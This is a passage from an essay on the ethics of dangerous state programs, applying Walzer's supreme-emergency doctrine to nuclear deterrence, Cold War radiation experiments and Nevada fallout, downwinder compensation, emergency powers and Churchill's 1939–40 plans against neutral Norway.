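Deterrence then looks ten times better. Kenny objects that this treats war like a storm or a flood, when it takes both sides to fight a nuclear war. The risk depends partly on what the government doing the calculation would decide. The same is true in a technology race, where a government can lower the risk of an accident by changing how fast it works.

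Shue's threshold is much higher than either of Walzer's. As Bass reports, Shue would count only the threatened extermination or enslavement of a nation as a supreme emergency, so the Soviet threat did not qualify. He treats Nazi Germany as an extremely rare exception, perhaps the only one, and he denies that bombing its cities helped to defeat it.

### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Walzer admits that deterrence rests on an immoral threat but thinks necessity can override this objection, while Kenny thinks nothing can. Kenny argues that if an act is wrong in all circumstances, it is also wrong to intend to do it in some of them. A judge may intend to imprison a man if a jury convicts him, because the imprisonment would then be legitimate. Massacring a city's people is never legitimate, so no government may intend to do it, even if it would act only after an enemy attack.

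Defenders of deterrence reply that leaders need not intend to retaliate, so long as the enemy cannot be sure that they won't. Kenny concedes this about the leaders, but argues that a country has the power to retaliate only if people throughout its chain of command are willing to kill millions when ordered, so its armed forces must treat this willingness as part of being a good serviceman. He thinks these peacetime attitudes matter more than they did in earlier wars, because cabinets then had time to change their minds, whereas a president facing a Soviet missile attack would have had about thirty minutes.

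Kenny asks defenders of deterrence what they would do if it failed. He is happy to discuss risks and costs with those who would surrender, but he says that anyone who would retaliate has "murder in his heart".

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, rejects the principle behind this argument, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. He describes a "special deterrent situation" that meets four conditions:

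1. A nation can probably prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack only if it really intends to retaliate against innocent people.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. Retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less.
4. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

By the fourth condition, retaliating would be wrong. But Kavka thinks the nation is right to form the intention to retaliate, because doing so will probably save millions of people and carries only a small risk that anyone will act on it. We normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, because the act is usually its only important effect. A deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does, and if it succeeds, the occasion to retaliate never arises. The nation may have no desire to retaliate.

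Kavka finds that this leads to a further paradox, because a rational and good leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong cannot sincerely intend it. Such a leader is, in Kavka's words, "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", and would have to become less rational or less good to form the intention. Kavka expects few real cases to meet his conditions, because a nation can often bluff instead, but he notes that many strategists thought a nuclear bluff would not work.

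His argument is convincing as a reply to Kenny's principle, but it depends on the risk staying small. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks the simple argument from wrongful intentions fails. According to Bass, he replaces it with an objection that takes account of how likely the weapons are to be used. This approach seems better because a government that keeps a few missiles under tight control may have the same conditional intention as one that keeps thousands ready to launch at the first warning, but the second is far more likely to kill people. If so, much of what is wrong with deterrence is the danger it creates, and the same objection applies to laboratories.

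### Necessity and realism

*Just and Unjust Wars* attacks realism, which Walzer describes as the view that self-interest and necessity rule in war and leave no room for moral judgment. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* (1997) replies that self-proclaimed realists rarely believe this. Their distinctive claim is that leaders may do whatever is required when the state's independence and survival are in danger. Thomas Jefferson put the laws of necessity and self-preservation above written law. The eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel disagreed, holding that a nation's right to preserve itself does not extend to means unjust in themselves.

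Walzer reluctantly sides with Jefferson on this question. Hendrickson concludes that Walzer begins by rejecting realism and ends by accepting some of its classic precepts. Hendrickson adds that states have always abused the appeal to necessity, because they tend to treat any loss of security as a threat to survival. He also notes that nuclear powers cannot appeal to the equality of states to defend keeping their own weapons while forbidding everyone else to acquire them, so they have to appeal to necessity or to world order.

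Walzer's defenders stress his efforts to limit appeals to necessity. Michael Joseph Smith makes this point in reply to Hendrickson, and Lund argues that the exemption is consistent with Walzer's criticism of realism. They have a good case about 1940, but when Walzer turns to deterrence, he drops both the time limit and the requirement of an exceptionally evil enemy. The charge of realism is therefore most damaging to his chapter on deterrence, which is the one that defenders of a peacetime program would cite.

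### Six arguments for acquiring the bomb

Walzer asks whether a country may threaten to use nuclear weapons but says much less about when it may set out to build them. Bass takes up this second question and examines six arguments that governments and scholars have used since 1945.

| Argument | Example | Main reply from Bass |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | China said in 1964 that it must have the bomb as long as the United States did | One state's wrong does not entitle others to repeat it |
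| Nationalism | Charles de Gaulle wanted the bomb for a seat among the great powers | Other people should not have to bear the risk for one nation's prestige |
| Democratic legitimacy | Indians and Americans have presented their democracies as safer custodians | In a nuclear crisis there is no time for a legislature to deliberate |
| Self-defense | Israel and Pakistan feared enemies with larger conventional forces | Some governments are not worth saving, and the rest must try other options first |
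| Peaceful effects | Some political scientists expect the bomb to prevent wars | Nobody knows the odds well enough to rely on them |
| Supreme emergency | Walzer defended Cold War deterrence in similar terms | States can claim an emergency too early and keep the weapons too long |

The consistency argument has no obvious stopping point. Soon after China got the bomb, it proposed to help Indonesia get one too. Bass thinks the resentment behind the argument is often justified, but that rich countries should respond to it with fairer policies rather than more bombs.

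The argument from peaceful effects depends on probabilities. Bass suggests that some people might accept a 1 percent chance of nuclear war to avoid a 99 percent chance of conventional attack, but that nobody sensible would accept the trade if both chances were 50 percent. He doubts that anyone could say what to do if the chances were 20 and 60 percent. The historical record is also inconclusive. States without nuclear weapons attacked states that had them in five cases, including Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982.

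Bass finds self-defense and supreme emergency the most convincing of the six arguments. Self-defense starts from a well-established right to resist aggression, and supreme emergency is the most extreme form of self-defense. But a state derives its right of self-defense from its people's rights, so the argument gives little support to a government like North Korea's, under which at least 600,000 people died in the famine of 1995–98. A defensive purpose also does not make destroying a city permissible.

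Governments also usually have other options. South Africa had scrapped its nuclear weapons by 1991, and Japan and South Korea rely on American protection. Ukraine fared much worse. It gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory and trusted Russia's 1994 promise to respect its borders, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

From these criticisms Bass derives a standard for what he calls the least bad proliferator, meaning the state with the best case for acquiring the bomb. Such a state would meet these conditions:

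- It faces a supreme emergency caused by a radically illiberal enemy.
- It has exhausted every other reasonable military and diplomatic option.
- Its government answers to its citizens, who could punish leaders for recklessly risking their lives.
- It uses the weapons only for self-defense, never for blackmail or prestige, and helps nobody else to get them.
- It avoids weapons that would tempt either side to strike first.
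- It works to settle its conflicts and disarms once the emergency is over.

Bass thinks this standard would probably disqualify every strategic arsenal in the world. Israel comes closest to meeting it, because Arab states and Iran have threatened to destroy it, but its claim holds only if it has taken all reasonable steps toward peace. Bass argued in 2020 that neither Vladimir Putin nor Xi Jinping was more threatening than Napoleon, whom Walzer explicitly excluded as a cause of supreme emergency. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine two years later makes that comparison less reassuring for Russia's neighbors. But the invasion gives the strongest new claim to Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, and does little to strengthen the claims of countries that already had them.

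The standard is stricter than Walzer's argument in a way that matters greatly for research programs. Bass says that a state may not wield weapons with global effects solely for its own society's benefit, because it also has duties to foreigners and future generations.

### Deterrence without threatening cities

Walzer's permission lasts only as long as governments have no other way to prevent an attack. Sagan (2023) argues in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that they now have another way. Missiles are much more accurate than during the Cold War, and some American warheads can be set to a small fraction of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Since the Obama administration, the United States has said that its nuclear plans must obey the law of armed conflict and that it will not intentionally target civilians.

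Sagan proposes five principles:

1. Base deterrence on threats to an enemy's armed forces and leaders, and stop relying on the mass killing of civilians.
2. Never plan to use a nuclear weapon where a conventional one would work, and otherwise use the smallest that will.
3. Never target civilians, even in reprisal for an attack on one's own.
4. Threaten nuclear retaliation only for nuclear attacks.
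5. Work in good faith toward global disarmament.

Sagan's reasoning is partly strategic. Dictators may not care much about their people's lives, but they do care about their own lives and power. An enemy may also think a threat to massacre civilians is a bluff. Sagan's proposal resembles Ramsey's plan, but Ramsey wanted the prospect of civilian deaths to frighten the enemy, whereas Sagan says that damage used for deterrence cannot count as collateral. In effect, Sagan accepts Walzer's objection and tries to design a deterrent that avoids it.

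If this deterrent works, the old threat to destroy cities is no longer necessary, and the emergency can no longer excuse it. But it is hard to know whether the deterrent would work. Sagan acknowledges that leaders who fear for their own lives or their missiles may strike first, but he would rather take that risk than depend on threats that nobody believes.

Walzer's worry about escalation also remains. Sagan describes a war game during the Obama administration in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO base in the Baltics. One group of officials chose a conventional response against Russian forces. A more senior group chose to use nuclear weapons on military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack.

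Rohlfing (2023) argues in *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence* that better targeting is not enough, because nuclear weapons could do catastrophic or even existential harm to humanity. Sagan shares some of this worry and compares relying on deterrence to walking across thin ice, which may break even if it has held so far.

### From threatening people to endangering them

Walzer applied his doctrine to nuclear deterrence, so he did not mean it only for wars. He used it to justify deterrence by a country at peace, facing a rival that had not attacked, for a period with no fixed end. He also thought that country could prepare its response in advance, because a deterrent has to be in place before an attack.

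But Walzer defends a threat and pays little attention to the program that makes it possible. He says that people accept deterrence partly because it has been "a bloodless strategy", and would not accept it for long if governments had to kill millions every so often to keep it credible. Building nuclear arsenals did harm people, most obviously through weapons tests. Walzer does not weigh those harms, so a government cannot cite his chapter as permission to inflict similar ones.

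Kenny distinguishes murderous policies, which a government must give up, from merely dangerous ones, which it must compare with the alternatives. Walzer needed supreme emergency because he thought deterrence was a commitment to murder. He considered describing deterrence as a risk imposed on innocent people, but replied that the risk depends on the readiness to kill them. A laboratory leak involves no such readiness. A program to build a new deterrent weapon might borrow Walzer's defense of the threat, but its managers would still have to justify the danger to everyone living near the laboratory or downwind of the tests.

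Kavka's defense is even harder to apply to a dangerous research program. If a deterrent intention works, the government never has occasion to do the harm it intends. But a research program can have an accident whether or not it deters anyone, and even a completely successful program will have exposed people to years of risk. The part of deterrence that most resembles such a program is the risk that nuclear weapons will be launched by accident. Neither Walzer's argument about threats nor Kavka's argument about intentions justifies a government's carelessness about that risk.

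Walzer's argument also gives more support to a country whose rival already has nuclear weapons than to one racing to build them first, because he wrote about a state that already has a nuclear-armed adversary. The Soviet Union was in that position in August 1945, but the United States was not, because nobody else had the bomb. If the country racing to be first succeeds, it puts its rival in the position that Walzer says no nation will tolerate.

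## Risk imposed on a government's own citizens

British leaders in 1940 ordered attacks on Germans to protect Britons. A research program rarely separates the people it endangers from the people it protects so clearly. The American nuclear program endangered hospital patients, uranium miners and farming families in Utah. Officials could not defend the risk to these Americans by saying that they were putting their own people first.

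### What leaders owe their countrymen

Walzer gives his permission only to people who hold political office, so a private AI developer could not claim it. The permission rests on his premise that leaders "cannot sacrifice their countrymen", which could mean that they may not let the nation perish or that they may not sacrifice any individual citizen. The difference hardly mattered in 1940, when the civilians being bombed were German, but it matters a great deal when a domestic program endangers a government's own citizens. If leaders owe protection to the nation as a whole, they may endanger some citizens to save it. If they owe it to each citizen, a leader who sends miners into poisonous air violates the same duty he uses to justify sending them.

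The collective reading fits Walzer better. He says leaders must choose collective survival over the rights that conflict with it, and he makes no exception for the rights of citizens. States at war also conscript people, which they could not do if leaders were never allowed to sacrifice a citizen.

Conscription is the best precedent for a government that wants to endanger its own people, but it has strict conditions. A legislature debates the draft in public, and small children are exempt. Conscripts know they are soldiers, and the army trains them, pays them and treats their wounds. A government that secretly exposes families to radiation has in effect drafted them without meeting these conditions. It has more authority over its citizens than over foreigners, but that authority comes from the citizens, and they cannot control a risk that officials hide from them.

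### Sharing the benefit

A defender of the program can argue that it does not sacrifice citizens, because they receive the benefit as well as the risk and would accept the program if they understood the danger from the rival.

This may be true on average and false for the people in most danger. Suppose a country of 100 million has a 2 percent chance of suffering an attack that would kill everyone, and a series of weapons tests cuts that chance to 1.9 percent. Fallout from the tests gives each of 200,000 people downwind a 1-in-100 chance of a fatal cancer. The tests save 100,000 lives on average and cost 2,000, but the two groups do very differently:

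- **Average citizen:** the risk of death falls by 1 in 1,000 and rises by 1 in 50,000.
- **Downwind resident:** the risk of death falls by 1 in 1,000 and rises by 1 in 100.

For the average citizen, the benefit is fifty times the cost. For someone downwind, the cost is ten times the benefit.

A person who did not know where in the country she lived would accept the tests, but the residents and the officials who choose the site do know. Hansson's rule would forbid these tests, because a system that puts nearly all its burden on one district is not equitable. The government could make the tests fairer by moving people away while they take place, checking their food and paying for their medical care. Inequality is therefore a reason to try changing how a program operates before abandoning it.

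The defender is also guessing what people would have said. A government confident that they would agree has little reason not to ask them, unless asking would help the enemy. It may have to keep a weapon's design secret, but a family can decide whether to leave town for a week without knowing the design.

### The human radiation experiments

In January 1994 President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate reports of unethical government experiments during the Cold War. The committee identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974. Most involved small doses of radioactive tracers, similar to those used in later medical research, and probably did not physically harm the subjects.

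Some experiments are much harder to defend. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how quickly the body excretes it, so they could estimate from a worker's urine how much he had absorbed. The first patient was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at the project's Oak Ridge site who had broken several bones in a car accident. The doctors did not expect the injections to help the patients and told few of them, if any, what the substance was.

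These injections come closer than an accident or a leak to what noncombatant immunity forbids. The doctors did not want to kill anyone, but they used people's bodies as a source of data. The experiment consisted of exposing the patients, so the exposure was not a side effect.

The injections began a month before Germany surrendered and continued for almost two years after Japan's defeat. Protecting plutonium workers was a good purpose, but this was not a supreme emergency, because the nation's survival did not depend on using unwitting patients. The project could have asked for volunteers. In his later work, Walzer permits dirty hands only when a community faces something close to its own death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes this as a dramatic shift from his original article. An official with a smaller purpose would have to rely on the earlier,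 looser version of his view, which is not a doctrine of supreme emergency.

Clinton's committee had to decide whether to judge these officials by the standards of their own time or by later ones. Its charge covered both, according to the abstract of its final report, the *ACHRE Report*. The choice makes less difference than one might expect, because officials had consent rules in the 1940s. The *ACHRE Report* traces a consent requirement at the Atomic Energy Commission to the agency's creation. In 1947 its general manager wrote that researchers needed patients' consent before giving them potentially harmful substances. In 1953 the secretary of defense adopted the Nuremberg Code, which American judges had drawn up at the trial of Nazi doctors and whose first principle is voluntary consent. But the Pentagon classified his directive as top secret, so the subjects it protected could not know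 about it, and many researchers never saw it.

An official might answer that a consent rule is a mistake in an emergency. The committee left some room for this type of argument in a footnote to its findings, which says that nobody is morally to blame for failing to carry out a morally unsound requirement. But it found no government policy from those thirty years that let researchers waive consent for reasons of national security. Officials had a consent rule and often neglected it, without weighing the patients' rights against the nation's survival and deciding, with regret, to override those rights.

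The committee found that officials hid experiments partly for reasons unrelated to the Soviet Union. They feared embarrassment, lawsuits and public misunderstanding. In an April 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to withhold documents about experiments on humans that might damage public opinion or lead to legal action. Walzer's doctrine cannot justify secrecy meant to avoid lawsuits, because lawsuits do not threaten a nation's survival.

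Officials also released radiation into the environment on purpose. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State released radioactive iodine so that the Air Force could practice detecting Soviet plutonium production from the air. This release, known as the Green Run, stayed secret until the 1980s. The public first learned of twelve other releases, in Utah, New Mexico and Tennessee, from a 1993 report by government auditors.

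The Green Run had a more serious military purpose than most of the experiments, since knowing how much plutonium a rival is making could matter greatly in a race. It also required only that the iodine be in the air, not that anyone be exposed to it. Even so, people near Hanford could not take precautions against a release they did not know about. The American Institute of Physics's science policy news service (AIP, 1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the radiation had probably done less damage than "the initial secrecy, however well motivated", and the later failures to be honest about it.

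### Fallout from Nevada

The United States conducted its first atomic test, Trinity, in New Mexico, and began testing in Nevada in January 1951. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)*, counts 928 tests at the Nevada site, which is about 65 miles north of Las Vegas. One hundred of these took place at or above ground level and released radioactive material into the atmosphere. The largest, in July 1957, had a yield of 74 kilotons, about five times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

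Much of the danger came from milk contaminated with radioactive iodine-131. The wind carried the iodine far from the site and it fell on pastures, where cows ate it with the grass and passed it into their milk. It then collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk. Children received higher doses than adults because they have smaller thyroids and usually drink more milk.

The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that iodine from the Nevada tests gave the 160 million people living in the country at the time of the tests an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads. Averages in the worst-affected counties were several times higher, and young children there received even more. The institute later estimated that the exposure would cause about 49,000 additional thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. Most people survive thyroid cancer, so the number of deaths would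 be far smaller, but these figures leave out leukemia and other cancers. The wide range also shows that a government may know little about the harm it has done, even decades later.

Officials could have reduced this harm without canceling any tests. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so after eight weeks less than 1 percent of it remains. With a warning, farmers could have fed their cows stored hay for a while, and dairies could have turned contaminated milk into powder or cheese and kept it until the iodine decayed. The Atomic Energy Commission did warn Kodak and other film manufacturers when to expect fallout, because it could ruin their film.

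Walzer describes Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War, shouting into cellars to check for civilians before throwing bombs in. Warning people about fallout is the peacetime equivalent. Even if the weapons were necessary, the US government had to show that it was also necessary to test them above ground in Nevada and to leave dairy farmers uninformed. It had been testing bombs in the Pacific since 1946, and it later conducted 828 of its Nevada tests underground. Underground testing was not an easy substitute in 1951, and the Pacific tests put other people at risk. But it is hard to think of a military reason for warning Kodak about fallout and not the dairy farmers.

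The uranium miners' case is similar. Radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, builds up in underground mines. Government doctors studied the miners for years while the men breathed air that experts already knew was dangerous. The committee found that at least several hundred miners had died of lung cancer, and that the government had neither required mine owners to ventilate the mines adequately nor properly warned the men. Ventilation would have cost money but would not have sped up the Soviet bomb program.

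Officials may have feared that honest warnings would frighten people and turn them against the tests. That worry is realistic, but if the program could continue only because people did not understand it, the government cannot also claim that they would have accepted the risk.

### Apology and payment

People who lived downwind first sued the government. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah found the government liable in the cases of ten cancer victims. An appeals court overturned his decision three years later, ruling that citizens could not sue over policy choices of this kind. Congress then created a payment program.

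In the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), the current version of a 1990 law, the U.S. Congress acknowledges that the tests put people's health at risk "to serve the national security interests of the United States". It accepts responsibility for the harm, offers "partial restitution" and apologizes on behalf of the nation. Claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness. They need only show that they lived or worked in a listed place for long enough and later developed a listed disease, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014), a web page it has kept up to date. This is fair, because doctors usually cannot tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other.

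The Justice Department decided nearly all the claims from the program's first 35 years as follows, according to its *Awards to Date 04/20/2026* (2026):

| Claimants, before July 2025 | Approved | Denied | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People living downwind | 27,311 | 5,311 | $1.37 billion |
| Uranium miners | 7,098 | 4,284 | $709 million |
| People present at tests | 5,768 | 4,007 | $422 million |
| Uranium millers and ore transporters | 2,417 | 877 | $242 million |

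The program lapsed in 2024. *Congress Lets Aid Program for Downwinders Expire*, in Arms Control Today, quotes Representative Cori Bush, who said that House Speaker Mike Johnson's office blamed the high cost of a Senate plan to expand the program. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that cost at $50 billion over ten years.

Congress revived the program in July 2025 in a narrower form. It doubled the payment for people who had lived downwind to $100,000 and added people who had lived near certain waste sites. The Justice Department (2026) announced on November 17, 2026 that it had awarded more than $1 billion under the revived law, bringing the total, including earlier awards, to more than $3.7 billion. It had approved over 14,000 of the more than 67,000 new claims filed.

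Walzer wants Churchill to admit the wrong done by the bombing, and he insists that people describe even necessary killings plainly, because "it doubles the crime to look away". Those who look away cannot remember the victims or work out where necessity ends. The act goes further than Churchill did toward meeting this standard. It describes unequal exposure frankly, naming a group of people, stating what the government exposed them to and why, and referring to "the burdens they have borne for the Nation as a whole".

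But Congress apologized for "the hardships they have endured", which is not quite the same as apologizing for a wrong. The act provides for restitution, which is owed to people who have been wronged, but also for "compassionate payments", a term that would suit people who had only been unlucky. In the 1990 text, as quoted by the Las Vegas Sun, Congress called the victims "unwitting participants". The current text refers only to individuals "who were exposed to radiation". Congress may have wanted wording that also covered soldiers and others who knew they were at a test, but the new wording omits that most of the victims had not been told.

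The payments also come only after somebody falls ill. A person who breathed the same fallout and stayed healthy receives nothing, although the government imposed the same risk on both. If imposing a serious risk without consent is itself a wrong, the apology also applies to the exposed people who stayed healthy.

Eligibility for compensation has depended as much on where someone lived as on how much radiation reached them. The original Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) covered only certain counties in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Senator Mike Crapo, in *RECA Assistance Available for Idaho Downwinders*, attributes this to a failure at the time to recognize that fallout crosses state lines. Idahoans and New Mexicans who had lived near the Trinity test were not covered until 2025, almost eighty years after that test. Montana is still not covered, though the National Cancer Institute found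 some of the country's highest average thyroid doses there. A House bill described in the Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* would add other places, including Guam.

The revived program will stop accepting claims at the end of 2027. Stone (2025) argues that this deadline undercuts the gains of the new law, because families do not know whether Congress will renew its commitment. The deadline makes the payments look more like a budget item than the settlement of a debt. It also excludes people whose cancer appears in 2028, though they have as good a claim to compensation as those who fell ill the year before.

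Relying on compensation is also dangerous because a future government could conclude that it may endanger anyone it is willing to compensate later. Walzer's view does not allow this, since a government that pays must still show that the act was necessary. Congress assumed responsibility for the harm without deciding which tests the country had needed, or whether it had needed to keep people uninformed. Clinton made a fuller apology to the subjects of the human experiments when he received his committee's report in October 1995. But he was apologizing for an earlier generation of officials, who never had to defend their decisions to the people they had endangered.

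### Who may declare the emergency

Walzer does not say who should check leaders' judgment before they override anyone's rights. The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, tested them and decided what was safe for the public. An agency in that position has a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger from the rival and play down the risks of its own work.

Emergency laws are usually designed to separate these roles. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, the cabinet declares an emergency, but parliament must vote on whether to confirm it, and even a war emergency expires after 120 days unless the government renews it. The United States tested weapons above ground in Nevada, with interruptions, for more than eleven years. A program of that length needs repeated authorization, because the evidence for the emergency will change.

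In *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006), the legal scholars Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin compare three ways for a democracy to deal with emergencies. It can keep its ordinary laws in force, or it can adapt them by giving officials special powers. The third approach, which Gross developed, keeps the law as it is but accepts that officials may sometimes have to break it. They must then openly admit what they did, and the public decides whether to approve it or punish them. Thomas Jefferson wrote similarly in 1810 that an officer who breaks the law out of necessity should "throw himself on the justice of his country".

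This resembles Walzer's account of dirty hands, except that it sets a procedure for what should happen afterward, which Walzer was unsure about. Officials cannot know in advance whether the public will forgive them, so they have a reason not to break the law unless they are convinced that they must. But this works only if the public learns the facts promptly. In the radiation cases the public learned the important facts decades later. By then many of the victims were dead and the officials had retired or died, so voters in 1995 could not punish anyone for what happened in 1947.

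The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar objects to the idea that emergencies have a separate morality. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), she argues that the same principles, including safety and rights, apply in normal times and in emergencies, although their relative weight may change. On this view, officials never get a general exemption from the rules and must justify each measure, much as the Atomic Energy Commission should have justified its silence toward the dairies separately from its need for a bomb.

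Tom Sorell is more sympathetic to strong emergency powers. In *Emergencies and Politics* (2013), he defends a moderate version of Thomas Hobbes's theory, in which people give up some of their own judgment about safety to a state that can protect them better. The theory explains why citizens might obey an evacuation order without first seeing the evidence, but it works less well when the state is the source of the danger. Hobbes held that people who submit to a ruler for protection keep the right to defend their own lives, even against that ruler. A person whom the government secretly exposes to radiation has given up some of her own judgment and lost some of the protection she was supposed to get in return.

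### Authorizing a secret program

Citizens cannot consent to a program they have never heard of, but their representatives might consent for them. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the atomic bomb and asked them to help fund it. Most members of Congress voted for the funds without knowing what they were for. Telling three leaders was better than telling nobody, but because they were sworn to secrecy, they could not consult their own experts or ask the people near the plants what they thought. They also approved only a budget, without deciding how much risk was acceptable.

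The political theorist Dennis Thompson suggested a more practical test in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He argues that a democracy may keep some policies secret as long as the public can debate and decide what kinds of secrets are allowed. A government could hide the design of a bomb under this test, but not the rules that protect people from the program. The Pentagon failed the test in 1953 when it classified its own consent requirement.

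A legislature could publish a limit on the radiation dose that any secret program may give a member of the public, require written consent for every experiment, and give independent inspectors access to classified sites. It could also set a date by which officials must tell people what they had been exposed to. None of these measures would have helped the Soviet Union build a bomb. If a program's existence must be secret, as with the Manhattan Project, the legislature would need to pass such rules in advance and apply them to all secret research, without knowing which programs they would cover.

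## Risk imposed on other countries

A legislature can limit a dangerous program on behalf of its own citizens, but it does not represent the people in other countries whom the program also puts at risk. A third country, meaning one that is neither running the program nor the rival it is meant to counter, has no vote on the program. Because that country is not part of the threat, Statman's self-defense argument does not cover harm to its people.

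Most writing on supreme emergency concerns the enemy's civilians, but when Churchill used the phrase in 1939, he was asking the British cabinet to override the rights of Norwegians, who were neutral and mostly sympathetic to Britain. Walzer discusses the case in chapter 15 of *Just and Unjust Wars*, before he turns to the bombing of Germany.

### The iron ore route

King Haakon VII proclaimed Norway's neutrality the day after Britain and France declared war on Germany. His foreign minister wrote that Norway never had "neutrality of thought". But Norway was small and almost disarmed, and its government wanted above all to keep the country intact and its people alive.

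Norway's neutrality helped Germany, which depended on iron ore from Gällivare in northern Sweden. In summer, ships carried the ore from the Swedish port of Luleå. When the Baltic froze, trains took it to Narvik, on the Norwegian coast, and German ships sailed south from there inside Norwegian waters, where the British navy could not lawfully interfere with them. Hitler therefore did not originally plan to invade Norway.

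Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed one scheme after another to cut this route. The boldest used the Soviet invasion of Finland as cover. Britain would send troops through Narvik and Gällivare to help the Finns, but only one battalion would reach Finland, while three divisions stayed behind to hold the ore fields and the railway. Churchill argued that Britain had "more to gain than to lose" from a German attack on Norway. The Norwegians evidently disagreed, since they repeatedly refused to let the troops through. The cabinet approved the expedition anyway, then shelved it when Finland sued for peace in March 1940.

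Churchill's smaller plan was to mine Norwegian waters and force the ore ships out to sea, where the navy could capture or sink them. Anthony Eden, who handled relations with the Dominions, told the Australian prime minister about this option and explained that mines should endanger Norwegian ships less than naval patrols would. In *Cablegram unnumbered 12 January 1940* (1940), Australia asked Britain to decide nothing until the Dominions had given their views. It also asked what help Norway and Sweden could expect if Germany attacked them.

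### Churchill's memorandum

In a note to the cabinet dated December 16, Churchill (1939) argued that Britain was fighting to restore the rule of law and protect small countries, and that if it lost, every small country in Europe would lose its independence. He concluded that Britain had a right, and even a duty, to temporarily set aside some of the laws it was defending. "Small nations must not tie our hands", he wrote, and the letter of the law must not obstruct its defenders "in supreme emergency". He also thought it wrong for Germany to benefit both from breaking the law and from its opponents' respect for it.

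Walzer finds two arguments in the note. One is that an emergency overrides the rights of neutrals. The other, the sliding scale, is that the better a country's cause, the more rules it may break.

Walzer rejects the sliding scale because it overlooks the people put at risk. The laws of neutrality exist mainly to protect the lives of neutral citizens and benefited the Germans only secondarily, but Churchill wrote as if Britain were claiming rights against the Germans. However just its cause, Britain was not entitled to endanger Norwegians unless they had lost rights of their own, and they had done nothing to lose any.

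The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who generally favored the sliding scale, held that a just belligerent could occupy a place in a neutral country only if there was a real danger that the enemy would seize it and do irreparable damage. Churchill would have struggled to meet this condition, because Germany had no need to seize Narvik. Walzer notes that Churchill might have replied that Germany already had all the benefits of seizing it without the effort.

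The choice between the two arguments also affects what Britain owes Norway afterward. On the sliding scale, Norway's rights shrink, so Britain may owe it nothing. If Britain overrides rights that remain in full force, it has wronged the Norwegians and must answer for it. Walzer thinks Britain should have acknowledged after the war that the mining broke international law. Instead, the Allies charged German leaders at Nuremberg with aggression against Norway and kept quiet about their own part.

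### Who decides that a threat is shared

Churchill answered the objection that Norway had done nothing wrong by arguing that it would be among the next victims if Britain lost, so Britain was fighting for Norway too. Walzer thinks this was a good argument to put to the Norwegians. He even accepts that a neutral state must not let other people die on its behalf. President Woodrow Wilson reasoned similarly in 1917, when he declared that neutrality was no longer "feasible or desirable". But Wilson was giving up his own country's neutrality, not another country's, as Churchill wanted to do.

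Walzer therefore asks whether the Norwegians had to make the sacrifice because they recognized the German threat or because the British did. He thinks the decision belonged to the Norwegians. He says a country with a just cause may not treat the members of a neutral people as "resources", even if that people is selfish or fails to see the danger.

A critic could say that this rewards bad judgment. If Norway really was next, its leaders were mistaken, and it is not obvious why their mistake should constrain anyone else. But belligerents make mistakes too. Looking back, Walzer finds it strange that anyone thought the outcome of the First World War could threaten peace and freedom everywhere. Entering a war also condemns some of a country's people to certain death, and their own government should at least be the one to make that decision.

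Neutrals may also understand the local dangers better. The Swedish Government's *Memorandum communicated by the Swedish Minister* recommended ways of getting weapons and technicians to Finland without appearing to join an international action. It warned that joint action by the two great Baltic powers would probably break Finnish resistance quickly, and that countries outside the Baltic could not prevent this. Sweden wanted to help Finland but had reasons to reject Churchill's preferred method.

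The same disagreement can arise in peacetime. Suppose a government developing a weapon believes that its rival has a 10 percent chance of conquering a neighboring country, and that the weapon would halve this chance. Developing it also carries a 1 percent risk of an accident that would be as bad for the neighbor as conquest. The neighbor agrees about the risk of an accident but puts the chance of conquest at 1 percent.

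| Whose estimate | Reduction in risk of conquest | Added risk of accident | Net effect on the neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points safer |
| The neighbor's | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.5 points less safe |

If both estimates are reasonable, Walzer's argument supports using the neighbor's estimate, because the neighbor's people would bear the risk. The government can share its intelligence and try to change the neighbor's mind, but it cannot justify the program as protection while relying on its own estimate.

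This does not give the neighbor an absolute veto. Walzer lets a state override the rights of neutral countries in a real emergency, and the state must then judge the danger itself. But once the neighbor has refused, the government can no longer claim to act on the neighbor's behalf. It has to show that its own situation is desperate enough to justify wronging a country that wants no part in the program.

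### April 1940

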